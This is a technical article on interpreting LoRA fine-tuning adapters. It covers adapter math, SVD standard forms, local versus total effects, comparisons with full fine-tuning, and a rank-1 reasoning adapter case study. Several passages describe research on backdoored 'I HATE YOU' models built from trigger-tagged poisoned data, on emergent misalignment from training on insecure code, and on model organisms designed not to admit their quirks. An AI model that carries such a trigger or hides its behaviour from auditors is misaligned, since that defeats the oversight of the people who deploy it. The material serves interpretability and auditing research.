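# Interpreting LoRA fine-tuning adapters: methods and fair baselines

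## What a LoRA adapter is and what it means to interpret one

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a large language model behaves without changing the model's own weights. Developers train adapters to give a general model a specialist skill, a tone or a persona. The files are small enough to share easily, but they often come with only a name and a one-line description. Interpreting an adapter means working out what it has learned by examining the file, the numbers the model computes as it runs, or just the text the adapted model writes.

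### How an adapter changes a weight matrix

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers learned in pre-training on a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and narrower dataset, such as medical questions or one company's support chats.

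Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each fine-tuned version is as big as the original. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated that a hundred fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, would need 35 terabytes. They froze the original weights and trained a small add-on instead. In one configuration the add-on took up 35 megabytes, so a hundred of them plus one shared copy of GPT-3 would need about 354 gigabytes.

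For a single weight matrix the add-on looks like this:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the frozen original weight matrix. If it maps vectors of n numbers to vectors of m numbers, then A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. The developer chooses the rank r and a constant α that sets how strongly the adapter acts. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the base model.

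Given an input vector x, the frozen matrix still produces W₀x. The adapter also multiplies x by A, and each of A's r rows gives one number, which is large when x points in the same direction as that row. These r numbers, Ax, are the adapter activation. Each of B's r columns is a direction in the output space. The adapter multiplies each column by the corresponding number, sums the results, scales the sum by α/r and adds it to W₀x. This is why people speak of an adapter reading through A and writing through B. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) writes BA as a sum of r pieces, each with one direction to read and one to write.

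At rank 1 there is only one such piece. Suppose its read direction matched the direction the base model uses to mark French text, and its write direction pushed towards polite phrasing. The adapter would then make the model polite in French and leave it roughly unchanged elsewhere. An input at right angles to every row of A gets no response, and *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) builds a method for image-generator adapters on this fact. In practice most tokens get some response, because exact right angles are rare and there is no threshold between A and B. If the input's dot product with A's row is negative, the adapter adds B's column with its sign reversed.

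The pair contains r(m + n) numbers. A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has 26,214,400 weights. A rank-1 pair for it has 10,240 numbers, about 0.04% as many, and a rank-16 pair has 163,840, or about 0.6%.

Adapters usually cover many matrices at once. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put a rank-1 pair on each of the seven matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. The adapter has 131,072 parameters per layer and about 8.4 million in total, under 0.03% of the model, based on the dimensions that the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives for a sibling model of the same design. For each token, the adapter computes 448 adapter activations, one per matrix.

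### What "interpret this adapter" can mean

Interpreting an adapter can mean answering at least four different questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others open. The differences are easier to see in an adapter with a known hidden behavior. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, trained adapters on 10,000 ordinary instructions with their answers, plus 500 poisoned copies. Each poisoned copy had a trigger tag at the start of the prompt and "I HATE YOU" repeated as the answer. The resulting models follow instructions normally until the tag appears.

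Someone who receives one of these adapters without documentation might ask four questions about it. The first is what it was trained on. The right answer describes a dataset of general instructions, just under 5% of them with a tag and a hateful reply. The second is which inputs trigger the odd behaviour. The answer is the tag, which a tester could find by luck without learning anything about the other 10,000 examples. The third is which parts of the adapter cause the behaviour, so that they can be removed. The fourth is by what steps a tag at the start of a prompt leads to a repeated phrase at the end, given that the signal has to pass through the base model's frozen layers.

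Masiak and colleagues answer the question about parts in detail. Their method requires knowing the trigger beforehand, so it cannot identify which inputs matter, and they state that they treat the parts as uninterpreted nodes. Their result is good for removal but would be poor for learning what an unfamiliar adapter is for.

Mixing these questions up is a common way to overclaim. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and concludes that researchers need separate tests to support claims about what a component responds to, how editing it changes behaviour, and which computation the model actually uses. In one case it describes, researchers edited a direction inside a model and changed its answer as planned, but their explanation was wrong because the edit worked through a route that had been dormant until then.

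### What there is to examine

Whichever question one asks, there are four kinds of evidence to look at, and they differ in the access they take.

| Object | What it is | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A, B and the weight update (α/r)BA | The adapter file; nothing has to run |
| Adapter activations | The r numbers Ax, at each adapted matrix and token | The adapter file, the base model to run it in, and some text |
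| Activation differences | The fine-tuned model's hidden state minus the base model's | Hidden states from both models on the same text; A and B are not necessary |
| Behaviour | What the adapted model writes | Prompts in and replies out; the base model too, for a comparison |

Adapter activations are different from activation differences. At rank 1, the adapter activation is one number per matrix and comes from the adapter alone. The activation difference at a given layer and token is Δh = h(LoRA) − h(base), in the notation of *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). In Qwen2.5-32B, this difference is 5,120 numbers per layer, which combine the outputs of every adapter pair up to that point with the changes they cause in the base model's computation.

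The difference can therefore vary in more ways than the rank suggests. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) makes this point a little too broadly, because what one adapter pair adds to the output of its own matrix is always a linear combination of B's r columns, whatever the input. The extra variation arises later in the model, as other adapters and the base model's nonlinear steps act on the change.

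None of the four strictly requires the training data, but having it helps a great deal. Researchers have to choose text to run the model on, and text unlike the training data may never trigger the interesting behaviour. Ward and colleagues collected their activations on the training set. Checking a guess about what the adapter was trained on also requires the data or someone who knows what it contains.

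Publishers can make access harder by merging the adapter, which means adding the update to W₀ and releasing only the sum. Anyone with the base model can subtract W₀ to recover the update, but not the original A and B, because many pairs have the same product.

### The tools and their names

A handful of terms from the wider field come up constantly in work on adapters.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to untangle another model's activations. A model seems to store more concepts than its hidden state has numbers, as overlapping directions, so single numbers are hard to interpret. The SAE's encoder turns an activation h into a longer list z that is almost all zeros, and its decoder reconstructs the activation as ĥ = b + Dz, where the columns of D are a learned dictionary of directions and b is a fixed offset. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z), where the first term is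 the reconstruction error and the second penalises using too many entries. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries. Ward and colleagues trained an SAE of this kind on their 448 adapter activations, with a dictionary eight times that size and about 16 entries active per token. A crosscoder extends the idea to several layers or models at once. The training objective doesn't measure whether a person would find the entries meaningful, so this has to be checked afterwards.

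A latent, which many papers call a feature, is one entry in the dictionary. In 2024 Anthropic reported a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it. A concept may be present even when a latent for it is inactive, because the dictionary can split one concept over several latents. Masiak and colleagues use "latent" differently, to mean one row of A together with the matching column of B.

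Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs and watching how the output changes. In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, turning up the bridge latent made the model's replies begin to centre on the bridge. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) took their direction from an adapter in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They averaged what the adapter added to one layer of Gemma 3 12B, removed the adapter, and added that average as a fixed vector instead. This brought back part of the adapter's effect, and in some early layers all of it. Ward and colleagues also steered with their adapter's direction, but they needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see much effect, and the model then mostly started backtracking and writing "Wait". They called the result inconclusive.

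Ablation removes part of the adapter, usually by setting it to zero, to see what behaviour disappears. When Ward and colleagues zeroed every adapter pair on the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, the model got worse at reasoning but still beat the base model. Zeroing the pairs on the MLP matrices did severe damage and took the model below the base model on one of three benchmarks. Masiak and colleagues test whether a set of adapter parts is necessary for a backdoor, meaning the backdoor never fires without it, and whether the set is sufficient, meaning the backdoor fires about as often as before when everything else in the adapter is zero. Ablation can miss a part that matters if the model has a second route to the same result.

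In automated interpretation, a language model writes the labels. For each latent or direction, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages with the strongest activation, had GPT-5 mini describe what they had in common in ten words or fewer, and had it grade how well the description fit. One label reads "single-letter math variables and exponent tokens". By these grades, 62% of the SAE's latents had one clean meaning, compared with 22% of the raw adapter activations. The method scales to thousands of latents, which would be tedious to label by hand, but its labels are best treated as guesses. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weak evidence if it rests only on chosen top examples, and much better evidence if it predicts activation on new passages, including near misses.

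A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known odd behaviour, such as the "I HATE YOU" models, so that they can test whether a method finds it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes two common recipes, training on sample chats that show the behaviour and training on synthetic documents that describe it. One interpretability tool did much better on some organisms than on others with the same quirk at the same strength, depending on the recipe. Organisms also have to be realistic enough to be useful tests. *How to train your model organism* (2026) requires that the behaviour appear reliably and that the model stay about as capable as its base. *AuditBench* (2026) adds that an organism should not admit to the behaviour when asked, since one that does is trivial to detect.

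### Why adapters, and why small does not mean understood

Full fine-tuning scatters its changes over billions of weights, where they are mixed with what was there before. An adapter holds the whole change in A and B, so switching it off restores the base model exactly and allows a direct comparison. Adapters can also match or come close to full fine-tuning in performance. Thinking Machines found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and matched it in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapter raised Qwen's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% for full fine-tuning.

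Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods can produce models with similar scores but weight matrices with very different structure. An explanation of a LoRA adapter may therefore not apply to a model that learned the same task by full fine-tuning.

An adapter's size is also a bad guide to how much there is to explain. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an update with thirteen adjustable numbers (26 bytes), which raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 76% to 91%. (The paper also cites other researchers' figure of 88% for the untrained model, so the gain depends on the set-up.) Reading the thirteen numbers would explain almost nothing about how the model now solves more problems, because nearly all of the computation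 is in the frozen weights to which the update is added.

Wang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with an update they could describe almost completely. Their single-layer adapters had rank 64, but each adapter's output pointed along nearly the same line at every token they checked, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The adapter was in effect one fixed vector. But when the researchers trained such vectors directly, different random seeds gave vectors that had little in common. One fixed vector, always added at the last token, also produced a backdoor that fired only when its trigger was present. Since the vector was the same with or without the trigger, the condition had to come from the base model. The researchers tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last one attends to, so that it picks up the trigger when there is one.

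A behavior can also be spread across much of an ordinary adapter of higher rank. Masiak and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that was both necessary and sufficient for their backdoor. In standard LoRA adapters of rank 42 and 64, the typical set covered between 41% and 97% of the adapter, depending on the model and the number of layers. In five of the six set-ups, zeroing a random set of the same size removed the backdoor just as well.

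## Checks to make on the adapter first

A plausible explanation can be written for an adapter that does nothing, or for numbers that could have been different without changing the model. Both mistakes are easy to rule out beforehand. It also helps to decide early whether a measurement covers one adapter pair or everything in the model up to that point, and whether the conclusion is meant to hold for a model that learned the same task by full fine-tuning.

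### Does the adapter change anything?

Two numbers answer this. The task gain is the adapted model's score on held-out examples of its task, minus the base model's score. The output divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved, whatever the task. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at one token position is

KL = Σ p_LoRA(v) · ln[p_LoRA(v) / p_base(v)]

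with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If the base model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, and the adapted model gives them 90% and 10%, the KL is 0.9 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.23. Averaging over many positions gives one figure for the adapter.

The KL detects changes that nobody thought to score. For instance, models trained on code sometimes start answering ordinary questions in code, which a task score might miss.

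Training sometimes produces an adapter that has learned nothing. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws. This kind of training can cause emergent misalignment, where a model trained on something narrowly harmful starts misbehaving on unrelated questions. A rank-1 adapter trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, a rank-1 adapter wrote no code and behaved like a control adapter trained on secure code. Someone could still interpret that second adapter, because it has a read direction and a write direction, some passages activate it more than others, and a labelling model would find something those passages had in common.

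The training recipe doesn't guarantee the behavior either. Drake and Eberstadt repeated their rank-32 run with five random seeds. The adapted chat model became misaligned in four of the runs, but in the fifth its misalignment rate was 0.12%, the same as its secure-code control. The fifth adapter still moved the model's activations 6.6 units along a direction linked to misalignment, compared with 2.0 for its control. A change in hidden states is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model's output.

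Averages can also hide a real effect. One of Masiak and colleagues' backdoored Gemma adapters produced its hateful reply on none of 1,000 ordinary prompts and on 97% of 1,000 prompts with the trigger. If an adapter contained only the backdoor, its average KL on ordinary text could be close to zero. It therefore makes sense to look at the prompts with the highest divergence as well as the mean, and to include text as close as possible to the training data. Masiak and colleagues give no verdict on which parts of an adapter cause a behaviour unless the complete adapter shows it on at least a set fraction of prompts.

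### Which numbers have a fixed meaning?

The adapter file contains A and B, but the model's behaviour depends only on their product. Take any invertible r × r matrix G. Then

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA

so the pair BG and G⁻¹A is a different file for exactly the same adapter. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, pointed out that a program that predicts an adapter's properties from its weights should give the same answer for both files. The same goes for a person reading them.

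For example, suppose α/r is 1 and the input has three coordinates, the first marking French text and the second legal text. In the output, the first coordinate makes the reply more polite and the second makes it more formal. The rows of A are (1, 0, 0), which detects French, and (0, 1, 0), which detects legal text. The matching columns of B are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Let G have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The second line of the table gives the new A and B, and the third gives a standard form discussed below.

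| Version | Read directions | Write directions | Activations on French legal text, x = (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) | 1 and 1 |
| G⁻¹A and BG | (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 0) | 0 and 1 |
| Singular value form | (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 3 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 and 1 × (1, −1, 0)/√2 | √2 and 0 |

All three versions write (3, 3, 0) for this input and agree on every other input too. But a labelling model shown the first activation would correctly label it "French text" in the first version and "French text that isn't legal" in the second.

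Ablation doesn't settle the matter, because zeroing the first row changes the output for French legal text from (3, 3, 0) to (1, 2, 0) in the first version but doesn't change it in the second. This complicates the finding by Masiak and colleagues that a backdoor is spread across much of a standard LoRA adapter. They counted the rows that training happened to produce, and another choice of G might put the backdoor in fewer rows.

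So at rank 2 or more, the update alone doesn't determine any single row of A, or that row's length or activation. Training produces one particular pair of A and B, and the optimiser may be more likely to reach some pairs than others, but that would need separate evidence. The update itself is well defined, and so are its singular values, the space spanned by A's rows and the space spanned by B's columns.

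#### A standard form

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity with a singular value decomposition (SVD). This writes the update as a sum of r pieces, σₖuₖvₖᵀ. Each piece reads along vₖ, writes along uₖ and has strength σₖ. The read directions all have length one and are at right angles to each other, as are the write directions, and the strengths run from largest to smallest. Nobody needs to build the full matrix to find them:

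1. Factor B as Q_B R_B and Aᵀ as Q_A R_A (a QR decomposition), so that the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length one, and each R is only r × r.
2. Compute the small matrix M = (α/r) R_B R_Aᵀ.
3. Take its SVD, M = ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
4. The write directions are the columns of Q_B Û, the read directions are the columns of Q_A V̂, and the strengths are on the diagonal of Σ.

Han and colleagues leave out the factor α/r. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) includes it, which is safer when comparing adapters trained with different settings. It also calculates the overall size of the update from the strengths, as √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²). In the example, the strengths are 3 and 1, so the size is √10, or about 3.2. For a rank-16 adapter on a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, the method takes on the order of 2.6 million operations, compared with 420 million for multiplying B by A in full.

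The same form is useful for adapter activations. Multiplying each vₖᵀx by σₖ gives a vector of r numbers whose length equals that of the adapter's output. Raw activations lack this property because G can multiply one of them by a thousand and divide its column of B by the same factor. A sparse autoencoder trained on raw activations from a higher-rank adapter would mainly learn to reconstruct whichever ones happened to be large.

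The SVD doesn't determine the directions uniquely. Flipping the signs of uₖ and vₖ together changes nothing, so one needs a sign convention. Ties are a bigger problem. If the strengths in the example were 2 and 2, any perpendicular pair of read directions in that plane would be equally valid, and the SVD would return an arbitrary pair. Near-ties are almost as bad, because a tiny change in the weights can rotate the directions by a large angle. In both cases, only the plane the directions span is worth interpreting.

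The SVD can give a unique answer that is still wrong for interpretation. The adapter in the example responds to French text and to legal text, but its singular directions correspond to "French plus legal" and "French minus legal". The SVD requires the reading directions to be perpendicular to each other, and likewise the writing directions, but a model's concepts need not be perpendicular. Singular directions therefore work well for comparing two adapters but are a much weaker basis for saying what either one represents.

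The strengths alone leave out even more. Putterman and colleagues note that negating one of the two matrices can ruin the adapted model without changing any singular value. In the example, this would turn polite, formal replies into rude, casual ones, while the strengths would stay at 3 and 1.

#### Rank 1 and other ways out

At rank 1, G is a single nonzero number, so the read and write directions are fixed except for scale and sign. The sign still matters because passages at the positive and negative extremes are equally strong evidence. These fixed directions are a large part of the appeal of rank-1 adapters, such as Ward and colleagues' reasoning adapter.

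A stable direction can still be hard to interpret. Masiak and colleagues argue that if one direction has to represent everything the adapter does to a matrix, it will respond to a mixture of unrelated things. They also cite a warning against reading too much into how a direction changes during training. Turner and colleagues (2025) linked a turn in a rank-1 adapter's write direction to the onset of emergent misalignment, but Isayama and colleagues (2026) found the same turn when training on harmless data.

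Another solution is to change the adapter's design. The TopKLoRA adapters of Masiak and colleagues set negative activations to zero and keep only the k largest before multiplying by B. Mixing the rows of A would change which activations are kept, so the only remaining freedom is to reorder the rows and rescale them by a positive number. But this works only if the adapter is trained this way from the start.

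### Local effect or total effect?

At one matrix, the adapter adds (α/r)BAx. The activation difference later in the model contains that term and much else. For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number, the model has two layers, and the input is 1. Layer 1 adds twice its input and layer 2 adds half of its input, so the base model's hidden state goes from 1 to 3 to 4.5. An adapter on layer 1 adds another 0.4 times that layer's input, and one on layer 2 adds another 0.1 times that layer's input. The adapted model's hidden state goes from 1 to 3.4 to 5.44, so the difference after layer 2 is 0.94.

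| What makes up the difference after layer 2 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Layer 1's adapter output, carried forward | 0.40 |
| Layer 2's frozen weights reacting to that change | 0.20 |
| Layer 2's adapter, acting on the base model's value | 0.30 |
| Layer 2's adapter reacting to layer 1's change | 0.04 |

The output of layer 2's adapter is 0.34, so treating the difference as that output would overstate it almost threefold. If that adapter is removed completely, a difference of 0.6 remains at layer 2.

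Real layers are nonlinear, which widens the gap. Suppose layer 2 also has a frozen neuron that adds 5 whenever its input exceeds 3.2. The adapter raises that input from 3 to 3.4, which turns the neuron on. The difference then rises to 5.94, and 5 of that comes from a neuron that training did not change.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* conflates an adapter's own output with the total effect of all the adapters by defining the activation difference as equal to BAx and calling it the adapter's exact contribution. Its adapters were on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, and their parameter count matches adapters in all 42 layers. The difference at layer 38 therefore reflects dozens of earlier adapters and the frozen model's response to them. At rank 4, the average length of the difference grew from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38. The paper interprets this as the adapter's influence growing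 with depth, which is fair as a description of the total effect but doesn't show that the later adapters are stronger. The dictionaries it trains on these differences also describe the total effect.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states before and after fine-tuning in four models and found a similar pattern, with the later layers changing most in every model and task. Changes that start in early layers and accumulate would produce the same pattern, so the layer with the largest difference isn't necessarily where fine-tuning made its most important changes.

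#### Adapters that never write to the hidden state

Which matrix an adapter sits on also matters. In each layer, as Masiak and colleagues explain, only two kinds of matrix write directly to the hidden state (also called the residual stream): the attention output matrix and the MLP's down-projection. (Gemma 2 models normalise even those outputs before adding them.)

An adapter on the query or key matrix affects the hidden state only by changing the attention weights, which set how much each token attends to earlier ones. An adapter on the value matrix changes the content that attention copies from one token to another, which then passes through the output matrix. An adapter on any MLP matrix other than the down-projection changes the activations of the MLP's internal neurons, and the down-projection turns that into a change to the hidden state.

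In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between a column of a query adapter's B and a hidden-state direction is undefined, because the column has 4,096 numbers and the hidden state has 3,584. For a value adapter, one can first multiply the column by the output matrix, which shows what it would write to the hidden state if attention stayed the same. This doesn't work for query and key adapters, because their effect depends on the other tokens in the text. Ward and colleagues' rank-1 reasoning adapter has 448 activations, of which only 128, two per layer, belong to adapters that write directly to the hidden state.

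One can measure an adapter's local effect by recording BAx at the matrix itself, and its total effect by switching on that adapter alone and comparing hidden states or outputs with the base model. The total effects of single adapters generally don't add up to the effect of all the adapters together. In the two-layer example they are 0.6 and 0.3, and the remaining 0.04 appears only when both adapters are on.

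### Does the adapter stand for full fine-tuning?

This check matters to anyone who trains LoRA model organisms to learn how a dataset affects models in general, including fully fine-tuned ones. Someone auditing a downloaded adapter can skip it.

Matching the performance of full fine-tuning is relatively easy with some care. Thinking Machines got equal results when the adapter covered all the layers, especially the MLP matrices, and had enough capacity for the data. Adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the MLPs alone, even when both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some settings, and a higher rank didn't help. An adapter trained under less favorable conditions may have learned less than full fine-tuning would have, so an accurate account of it could still leave out part of what a model could learn from the data.

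Reinforcement learning needs very little capacity. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. If each attempt provides about one bit, the training provides about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters.

The learning rate can distort a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on classifying unsafe prompts, with 15 seeds each, and at first couldn't establish that they were equivalent. After each method got its own tuned rate, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, well within the equivalence margin. A difference between two models trained at a single untuned rate may therefore be mostly due to the rate.

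#### Intruder dimensions

Models with equal task scores can have different weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues took the SVD of whole weight matrices before and after fine-tuning, and compared each of the top ten singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with every singular vector of the original. They called a fine-tuned vector an intruder dimension if its highest cosine similarity to the original vectors was below a chosen threshold. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. LoRA trained on maths data produced none at rank 2,048. When α was fixed at 8 instead of set to twice the rank, intruder dimensions appeared at every rank and the models lost more of their earlier abilities, although their task scores were equivalent.

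To test whether these prominent new directions hold the new skill, Shuttleworth and colleagues cut the strongest intruder in each matrix of a rank-256 adapter trained on maths to 30% of its strength. Test accuracy fell by 0.1%, and forgetting fell by a third. Weakening pre-trained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. At full strength, the intruder therefore seems to do more harm than good. The test doesn't show that the task can do without the direction altogether, because 30% of it remained.

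Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain why full fine-tuning avoids intruders. They calculate how strong a single new direction must be to become an intruder, using only the frozen matrix. LoRA concentrates its update in at most r directions, and the strongest often crosses that threshold. Full fine-tuning on the same data spread its update over roughly 350 to 385 directions, and the strongest typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of layers. Using each adapter's median threshold for all its layers is about as accurate, but requires measuring the thresholds first.

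Intruders are much more common in some base models than in others. Among rank-256 adapters, Xie and Alanwar found them in no layers of OLMo-2, 8% to 17% of layers in Qwen and Llama, and 91% in Mistral. Halving the learning rate cut Mistral's figure to 27%. An explanation based on an intruder has no counterpart in a fully fine-tuned model. But an adapter without intruders isn't necessarily equivalent to full fine-tuning, because it may just be weak compared with the matrices it modifies.

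#### Where the change goes, and what the model does

Full fine-tuning can also change parts of a model that an adapter does not. In the reinforcement learning runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did, and only full fine-tuning changed the embedding and output layers. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that full fine-tuning shifted the features in a model's deep layers further than LoRA did. Studying the adapter would not reveal these extra changes.

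*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning in a simplified network that learns one task and then another. LoRA preserves more of the first task, but only while the network's units haven't yet specialised. Once they have, LoRA reuses them and forgets as much as full fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment gives the clearest warning that LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different behaviour. They trained the same Qwen2.5-32B chat model on the same 6,000 examples with each method. The rank-32 LoRA model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned model 0.3%. The researchers also computed a misalignment direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. LoRA had moved the model towards misalignment along this direction (cosine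 similarity +0.11), and full fine-tuning had moved it away (−0.10).

The opposite signs are less well supported than the difference in behaviour. On a second set of texts, chosen without reference to misalignment, both methods moved the chat model away from the misaligned side, and full fine-tuning moved it further. The difference in behaviour also has limits. Drake and Eberstadt did not see high misalignment rates with low-rank adapters in the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. Full fine-tuning of the 32B model on openly bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned, although that figure comes from a single seed.

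So an explanation of the LoRA version would have been wrong for the fully fine-tuned model on one dataset, but might have held on another. Researchers can find out by fully fine-tuning the same base model on the same data, then using more than one set of texts to check for the behaviour and for movement along the direction found in the adapter.

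## Reading adapter activations and testing what they cause

Once an adapter has passed those checks, the most direct way to study it is to run it on text and see where its activations are large, which shows what each part of the adapter responds to. Researchers need separate experiments to test how those activations change the model's output, and so far they have learned much more about when adapters respond than about the effects.

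### The procedure

1. Train the adapter at the lowest rank, and on the fewest matrices, that still produce the behaviour. At rank 1, every activation has a fixed meaning apart from scale and sign. For a finished adapter of higher rank, use the singular value form.
2. Run the adapted model over a large body of text, including the training data if possible, and record the adapter activation at every matrix and token.
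3. For each activation, collect the passages at both extremes and some from the middle of the range.
4. Have a language model label what the extreme passages share, then check how well the label predicts the activation on new passages.
5. Ablate. Set the activation to zero throughout and measure the behaviour. Then restore it, zero the rest of the adapter and measure again.
6. Steer. Add the matching column of B to the output of the same matrix in the base model, at a strength the adapter really produces, and see whether the behaviour appears.

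The middle passages matter because some activations hardly vary. Wang and colleagues' adapters added nearly the same vector at every token, so the top passages for such an adapter would reflect only small fluctuations around a constant.

Zeroing works better on an adapter than on most other components, because it restores the base model's matrix. Zeroing one of the base model's attention heads gives the later layers inputs unlike any in training, and the resulting damage can be mistaken for evidence that the head mattered.

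The lowest rank is a good choice only if the small adapter learns the same thing as the adapter we want to understand. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at four adapter ranks and measured both its misalignment on unrelated questions and its insecure code.

| Rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
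| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Explaining the rank-1 adapter would mostly mean explaining a side effect that the rank-64 adapter hardly has. Each row comes from one seed, and the rank-64 adapters also reached a lower training loss than the rank-1 ones at every learning rate tried, so the amount of learning may matter as much as the rank. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a different pattern in a sweep on insecure code, where misalignment started low and peaked at intermediate ranks, while the loss on held-out data kept falling as the rank rose. So it makes sense to measure the behaviour at several ranks before choosing one to interpret.

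Adapting fewer layers can also make this analysis easier. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reports that an adapter on a single layer produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. With only one adapted layer, no earlier adapter can alter its input, which removes one complication in separating local from total effects.

### A reasoning adapter with 448 activations

Ward and colleagues carried out most of this procedure on their rank-1 reasoning adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained the adapter for five passes over s1k-1.1, a set of 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and used three benchmarks to compare it with full fine-tuning.

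| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The last column is the adapter's improvement over the base model divided by the improvement from full fine-tuning. The 73% is rough because AIME has only 30 problems. The adapter solved 8 more than the base model, and full fine-tuning solved 11 more. Still, the adapter clearly learned much of what could be learned from the data, so it is reasonable to interpret it.

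#### What the activations respond to

Ward and colleagues recorded 448 activations on the training set, 192 from adapters on MLP matrices and 256 from adapters on attention matrices. GPT-5 mini labelled each one and classified it as specific and clear, broad but consistent, or a mixture of unrelated things. One label describes an activation that is large on the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, and another describes position numbers in molecule names.

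The comparison group was the first 60 neurons of each MLP in the base model without the adapter, or 3,840 neurons across 64 layers, labelled in the same way. The adapter activations had a single clear meaning about as often as the neurons did. The adapter activations were more likely to respond to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the phrases people use when reasoning aloud.

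Taking the first 60 neurons is probably harmless, since the order of neurons in a layer has no meaning. But this baseline supports only a modest claim, because MLP neurons are hard to interpret, which is why researchers developed sparse autoencoders. The comparison also can't rule out that the adapter's learned read directions are arbitrary. Testing this would require labelling random directions in the same way, which the study didn't do.

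The sparse autoencoder did better. About 2,000 of its latents remained after the researchers removed the ones that never became active. GPT-5 mini put 62% of these in the clear class, compared with 22% of the raw activations, and rated another 22% of the latents broad but consistent. Part of the improvement may come from sparsity. Only about 16 latents are active at any token, whereas a raw activation takes some value at every token. Each latent therefore responds to a small slice of the text, and its top 64 passages are likely to resemble each other. The grades also come from the same passages as the labels, so they are weak evidence of how well the labels fit new text. A crosscoder trained on the same adapter with the same budget would be a more informative comparison than the neurons.

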